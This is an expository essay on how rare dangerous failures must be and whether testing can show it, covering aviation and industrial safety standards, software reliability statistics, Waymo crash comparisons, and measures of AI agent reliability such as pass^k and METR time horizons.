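The multipliers 0.4 and 0.2 are a certificate that the plan is optimal. Every linear program with a best plan has such a certificate, and the simplex method produces it along with the plan. A user can therefore choose the method for its speed on typical problems and still have a proof for the particular problem being solved. The proof would be just as valid if a neural network had guessed the plan and the multipliers. If the guess were bad, the check would reject it and the user would have no answer, as with self-proving models.

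A statistical machine can guarantee that a single answer is correct if there is an exact rule for correctness and a practical way to apply it. Sorting, factoring and formal mathematics have such rules, but tumour recognition does not, because no formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show a tumour. For tasks like this, a certificate can guarantee that the answer will not change if the input is altered in specified ways. Conformal prediction can guarantee how often its prediction sets contain the correct answer within specified groups, but neither method guarantees that the model has read a particular patient's scan correctly.

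An exact rule may still be wrong. If the factory's manager enters 9 as the second limit when the machines can only manage 8, the plan certified as best is one the factory can't carry out. The robustness test for images has a similar fault when it requires the answer "horse" for a picture that no longer looks like a horse. Specifying the permitted changes is harder still for language models, because attackers can mislead them with wording that no short list of changes would cover. Proposals to build provably safe AI also face this difficulty. A proof about a braking system can show that the car will stop before an obstacle its sensors report, but only measurements on real roads can show how often the sensors miss one.

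## How rare must dangerous failures be, and can testing show that they are?

Road tests can show how often a car's sensors miss an obstacle only if the misses are common enough to count. In the most dangerous machines, failures should be far too rare to measure this way. The rules for aircraft, railways and chemical plants limit the failure probability, which is the chance of a dangerous failure per use, per hour or per mile. Such a limit is a form of Wiener's criterion with a loss of 1 for a dangerous failure and 0 for everything else. A few failures in every hundred may be acceptable in an email filter, while the limit for an airliner's flight controls is about one in a billion per hour.

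### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, classifies the possible failures of an airliner's systems by how much harm they would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a limit for each class, as an average over flight hours:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
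| Major | Distress or injuries, a less efficient crew | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 from each class to the next. If failures in each class are also 100 times as bad as those in the class before, all four classes have the same expected loss at their maximum permitted probabilities.

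The figure of one in a billion came from dividing a target for all of an aircraft's systems by 100. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of accidents, or about four in every 10 million flying hours. The target for all systems together became less than one such accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill, so the target for each was less than one in a billion hours.

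Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure condition at its limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average.

Besides using probabilities, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers have to assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, and show that the aircraft survives. This is a worst-case guarantee over single failures, with a few narrow exceptions, and the probabilities mostly matter for combinations of failures. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA has replaced probabilities with requirements for particular design features or reliability tests, because too many factors can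 lead to an evacuation.

Software does not wear out, so any fault in it is there from the first day. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement did not cover software faults. For these faults, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which engineers check the requirements, the design and the finished system by prescribed methods. The checks give reasons for confidence but no failure probability.

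IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, combines numbers and prescribed methods in a similar way. It starts with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how much protection each hazard needs. Suppose that pressure in a chemical tank gets dangerously high once in ten years, and that the owners can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to level 3 of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

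Each level has a range of permitted failure probabilities and a list of recommended development methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. At SIL 4, for example, the standard highly recommends testing software on statistically chosen inputs. It also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

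### Why testing takes so long

The difficulty follows from a short calculation. If a machine fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure probability of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to make that chance at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

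The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. An AI agent that completes 100 tasks in a row has therefore shown only that it probably fails on less than 3% of such tasks. To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester must run it without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. If the machine fails once during the test, the tester needs about $4.7/p$ trials in all.

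The table applies the rule to the highest failure probability that IEC 61508 permits at each level. The standard counts failures per demand for systems that rarely have to act, such as emergency shutdowns, and failures per hour for those in continuous use.

| Level | Limit per demand | Demands without failure | Limit per hour | Time without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
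| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Engineers can simulate 30,000 emergencies for a shutdown system, so testing can support even the highest level for that kind of system. For a controller that runs all the time, testing is impractical at every level unless many copies run at once, and even 10,000 copies would need 34 years to meet the aircraft target. Test inputs must also have the same distribution as inputs in real use, and a change to the software may mean restarting the count.

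In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers repair its faults, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for this program and five others to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Just waiting for the last fault that had to be repaired to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

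Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test would give confidence that it hadn't.

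Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive choices, either to accept much less demanding targets for life-critical software or to give up measuring whether it meets its targets. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers quantify other risks, but they also concluded that nobody could show that complex software met the most demanding targets.

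### What prior evidence can add

The $3/p$ rule uses only the test results, although an engineer usually knows something about a machine before testing it. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in.

With a prior that represents complete ignorance, the result is no more encouraging. Littlewood and Strigini show that after $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

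$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

A better prior would help, but few engineers can justify a whole distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The method considers all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. It resembles distributionally robust optimisation, with a set of beliefs in place of a set of input distributions.

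Suppose the target is $p$ and an engineer has confidence $c$ that the true failure probability is at most $p/10$. The least favourable prior puts probability $c$ on exactly $p/10$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ trials without failure, the confidence that the machine meets the target is

$$\frac{c\,e^{-np/10}}{c\,e^{-np/10} + (1-c)\,e^{-np}}$$

Setting this to 95% gives the length of test required for a target of one failure in a billion hours:

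| Confidence before the test | Trials needed | Time for the aircraft target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3/p | 373,000 years |
| 80% | 1.7/p | 198,000 years |
| 90% | 0.83/p | 95,000 years |
| 94% | 0.21/p | 24,000 years |
| 95% | none | none |

The test is feasible only when the engineer is already almost convinced that dangerous failures are rare enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a practical amount. It could, but the safety argument would then rest mostly on the evidence for that confidence.

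Such evidence is hard to get. One source is the record of the development method. If all of the last $n$ products made by a method met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will do so at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

It takes 18 successes to reach 95%, and somebody has to show that each of those 18 products was ultra-reliable. Mathematical proofs are another source of evidence, but a proof may contain a mistake or rest on a description that doesn't match the real product and its surroundings.

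Researchers have more recently sought less than a lifetime guarantee. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with a set of possible priors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which uses bounds of this kind. The operator releases a few vehicles for a limited period, then extends the release as failure-free experience accumulates.

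By the ignorance formula, a fleet with a million failure-free hours has a 95% chance of completing another 50,000 without failure. The operator can justify each small extension this way, but the risks add up. The chance of getting from a million hours to a billion without failure is only one in a thousand. Staged release limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, but it can't replace starting with a good reason to expect success.

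### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Hardware engineers reach very low failure probabilities without testing for thousands of years by combining parts they can test. John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem appeared in the game between gunner and pilot, studied this in the 1950s. Three parts do the same calculation, and the machine uses whichever answer at least two of them give. If each part fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

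$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For parts that fail 1% of the time, this is 0.0298%, or about one failure in 3,400 instead of one in 100. The device that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the total failure rate rises to about 0.13%, mostly because of the vote counter.

The same idea can be applied to software. Three identical copies of a program would fail on the same inputs, so separate teams write different versions from one specification. The gain in reliability depends on whether those versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million and process one input a second. If the failures are independent, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, we can conclude from the separate versions' failure rates only that the voting system's probability of failing in any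 hour is between zero and 1%.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of the assumption that versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on only 0.07% of them. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input at most about 170 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

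Programmers may make similar errors, but Littlewood and Strigini give another reason that would apply even to teams with nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. Two separately written versions both fail with probability

$$E[d(x)^2] = \big(E[d(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[d(x)]$$

where the averages are over the input distribution. The first term is what independence predicts, and the variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that each version fails on 7% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment, but two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts.

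According to *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, the evidence is clear that using several versions still brings some gain over using one, but the size of the gain is disputed. No feasible test can settle that dispute for an ultra-reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

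### Counting crashes

Cars fail much more often than aircraft systems are supposed to, which makes their safety easier to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the $3/p$ rule a fleet would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

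without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly 100 deaths. By the conservative Bayesian calculation, someone already 94% confident that the cars were ten times as safe as people would need only about 20 million miles.

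The robotaxi company Waymo, a sister company of Google, has driven almost exactly the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most.

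| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The published reductions imply that Waymo had about 183, 80 and 3 crashes of these kinds. The intervals treat those counts as random and the human rates as exact, so they do not account for the possibility that the comparison is unfair.

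The comparison could be unfair because people leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even slight ones. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

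The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently checked how often Waymo's cars crash in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The range is about 59% to 75% if we allow only for chance in Waymo's crash count. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

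The IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's data show the largest improvement in injury crashes at intersections, with 15 compared to the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%.

These effects are large, and chance is not a plausible explanation for them. But they don't settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A national death rate that includes freeways would also be a poor comparison for cars on city streets. And the miles were driven over several years by changing versions of the software, so they don't show how the next version will perform.

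### Is it enough to beat the average driver?

The average driver is an undemanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Waymo has compared its system with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in collision-avoidance tests. It has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

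To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose half of the human injury crashes involve a drunk or distracted driver, and that those drivers account for very few miles. The rate for everyone else would then be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower, instead of 82%.

A lower total may also hide new kinds of failure. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes and the machine has 18, it may have prevented 82 and caused none, or prevented 90 and caused eight that any competent driver would have avoided. In the second case, some people are hurt who would otherwise have been safe. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate figures can make unusual cases of this kind seem less important.

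American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and nearly all drivers know it. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. No child was reported hurt, so this plainly dangerous behaviour did not show up in the injury statistics.

There is a good case for accepting some new failures. If a regulator kept the machine off the road until it never failed where a person would succeed, the regulator would prevent the eight crashes but allow the 90. That policy is hard to defend for ordinary injuries if the figures are reliable. The same reasoning is more contentious for irreversible harms.

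But there are good reasons to look beyond the total. Engineers can often repair a specific failure once they know about it, so we rarely have to choose between accepting the machine as it is and banning it. A reduction averaged over everyone may also leave one group worse off, just as the image classifiers did worse on waterbirds on land. Waymo's figures, however, show reductions of more than 80% for each of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. And because thousands of cars run the same software, a bad update could cause the same mistake in every city on the same day, whereas human drivers' mistakes are much less closely linked.

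Waymo relies on a safety case to show that its cars are safe enough, rather than presenting the crash comparison as proof. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo has to make this argument before release, when that version has no crash record of its own.

### Standards for machines that learn

Older safety standards are poorly suited to machine learning because they assume that engineers can write down what each component should do and check the design against it. Nobody can do that for recognising pedestrians or tumours. A learned component can also do harm when nothing in it has broken.

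ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with this second problem in road vehicles. A camera that fails to detect a cyclist against a low sun may be working as designed but still not be good enough for the task. Developers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that cause such failures and search for unknown ones. They also have to set and justify a criterion for acceptable remaining risk. The standard doesn't set a single failure probability for all vehicles.

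ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring after release, and calls for developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within about six years. Like the FAA's development assurance, these methods give grounds for confidence without measuring a very small failure probability.

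Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in medical devices and hiring. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must also resist attacks, such as adversarial examples, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups.

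Under the original Act, these duties would start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article does not define "appropriate" with a number, so a provider has to decide how rare failures should be for a given use and defend that decision to whoever assesses the system.

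## How reliable are today's AI agents beyond their average score?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Developers usually report its accuracy as an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. People who use the agent every day also need to know whether it fails on the same tasks each time, which they can't learn from the average.

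Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of solving any task, while another always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. A measure called pass^k separates them. It is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of $k$ attempts. If the agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$ on each attempt, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

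| Measure | 90% chance on every task | Always solves 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Solved in all of 8 attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in 8 attempts | nearly 100% | 90% |

An agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if every attempt at every task has an independent 10% chance of failing, and 90% if the agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Which agent is better depends on the job. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended would prefer the one that always fails on the same requests, because staff can learn to handle those. A programmer who can test every answer would prefer the one that fails at random, since a second attempt raises its success rate from 90% to 99%.

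### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tool failures with a probability of 20% |
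| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How harmful are its failures? | A language model looks for broken rules and grades the harm |

The study first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the newest ones. The models attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also handled airline customers' requests from τ-bench, whose designers introduced pass^k in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task looks both inaccurate and overconfident.

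Over 24 months of releases, average accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs but not on others. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

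The study shows that better average scores do not automatically make agents reliable, but its overall reliability score probably understates progress. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so those parts had little room to rise.

The measure of consistent outcomes also has a peculiarity. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$, the measure is

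$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Rabanser and colleagues corrected an error in this calculation after readers of the first version pointed it out. A task counts for 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, so an agent that fails every task is rated perfectly consistent. Suppose an old model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while a new model always solves the first half and solves each of the rest half the time. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 75% and no task becomes less likely to succeed, but with many runs $C$ falls from 1 to about 0.5. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. With only five runs, $C$ is also too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

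One objection to this whole approach, that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, holds when the average score is close to 100% but is much weaker at 90%. An agent with an average of 99.9% must have a pass^8 of at least 99.2%, however its failures are distributed. At an average of 90%, pass^8 can be less than half the average.

Predictability matters because a person can check the answers an agent is unsure of. Rabanser and colleagues measured it with the mean square error again, this time between the agent's stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

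$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t - y_t)^2$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91. It is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate on average, but that confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Their discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

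The newest models also broke fewer rules in the airline tests, and most violations were not severe. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score is also an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the mean severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits high-severity violations on 1% of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits low-severity violations on 4%.

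These results also depend on the scaffold, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and may retry failed steps. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that changing the scaffold moved one model's τ-bench score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their own benchmark, agents must retrieve trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold handled so much of this task that a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading models. When the models had to do the work themselves, their scores differed widely. GPT-4o came fifth of eight on average but scored zero in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

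### Half the time, or nearly always

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to each agent's results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the data. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

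GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Half the time is a low standard for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a task, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, though METR later corrected an error that affected its measurements. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026, completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't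 sure they trust it*. Its 80% horizon was 4 hours, by the figure in Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we take 16 hours as its 50% horizon, METR's formula becomes very simple. With $t$ in hours,

$$p(t) = \frac{16}{16+t}$$

For a 99% success rate, $t$ would have to be only about 10 minutes. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives about 7 seconds.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to horizons at other success rates.

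The curve is also unreliable for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model that falls short of 99% on half-hour tasks may therefore do little better on ten-minute ones. Even the 80% horizons are disputed, because METR derives them from the same curve, whose shape may be wrong. According to a reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, they are off by a factor of about ten.

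The 50% figures also have wide margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and in a separate note that month, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

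### Which half?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent solves half of the tasks every time or all of them half the time. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between". On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task on all of eight attempts, was about 33%. With the same 50% success rate, pass^8 would have been 50% if GPT-5 were completely consistent and 0.4% if it had an even chance on every task.

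"Always" is loose here because METR usually runs each task six times. Six successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence.

Repeated runs also add less information than their number suggests. With the results split into thirds, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about two thirds. In general, $n$ results with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair are worth about

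$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. Six runs of one task are therefore worth only about 1.4 runs of different tasks. A tester who wants a more accurate average should add tasks, while one who wants to know pass^k has to repeat them.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and results that software can score. Real work is usually messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

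| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rapid gains are averages over very different kinds of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, 35% at starting training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who relied on the overall rate would trust agents too much with some jobs and too little with others.

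Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, which Naam takes as evidence that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work.

Some of that gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. It times skilled people who are new to the project, but someone who knows the project well may need as little as a tenth of the time. The same agent could then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours by METR's timing and 24 minutes by an employee's. A three- to fourfold gap still remains, so Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised. A test at the research organisation Epoch AI supports a similar conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How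 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A constant chance of failure at each step

Why does success become less likely as tasks get longer? In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple answer. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps and the agent has the same chance $h$ of a fatal mistake at each one. Its chance of finishing is

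$$(1-h)^n$$

With a 1% chance of failure per step, the agent completes 69 steps half the time, 22 steps 80% of the time, and just one step 99% of the time. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person needs, this becomes

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with $T_{50}$ as the half-life. The model predicts every other horizon from that one number. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it can be compared with the curve for Claude Mythos Preview:

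| Success rate | METR's formula | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 58 seconds | 83 seconds |

In both columns, cutting the permitted failure rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the horizon about ten times shorter. To complete one-hour tasks 99.9% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of roughly 700 hours under a constant failure rate, or 1,000 hours by the other formula. If the 50% horizon starts at 27 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach those lengths in 17 to 19 months. This forecast also assumes that the curves keep their shape, and the 99.9% success rate would still be measured on benchmark tasks.

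Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results reasonably well, and the table shows that it is not far off for Mythos Preview. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. With a constant failure rate, that model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes, but the reported figure was 27 minutes.

GPT-5's results are harder still to reconcile with the constant-failure-rate model. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, it would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5 did so on about two thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard also fits the model poorly, because an agent with a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 30 minutes would complete 2-minute tasks about 95% of the time.

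The model may still be roughly right for a single task if different tasks have different failure rates. Some tasks need a skill the agent lacks, so it nearly always fails, while others of the same length are routine. Averaging over these tasks gives a success rate that drops quickly at first as tasks get longer and then levels off, which would explain why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was so short. The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many steps it involves. In addition, agents can find and repair their own mistakes. If an agent goes wrong on 5% of steps but corrects four fifths of those errors, only 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error. Better checking would therefore lengthen its horizon even if it made just as many mistakes.

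### Estimating failures too rare to count

None of these benchmarks can measure a failure that happens once in a million runs. By the $3/p$ rule, ruling out such a failure directly takes 3 million tests, and a popular model may receive that many requests within hours. Researchers have tried two ways to reduce the number of tests needed.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers involve chance, so every request has some probability of producing a given harmful answer, even if none appears in testing. Researchers can often calculate that probability from the model's output probabilities or estimate it from repeated samples. Jones and colleagues used the highest probabilities they found to forecast how high the maximum would be across many more requests.

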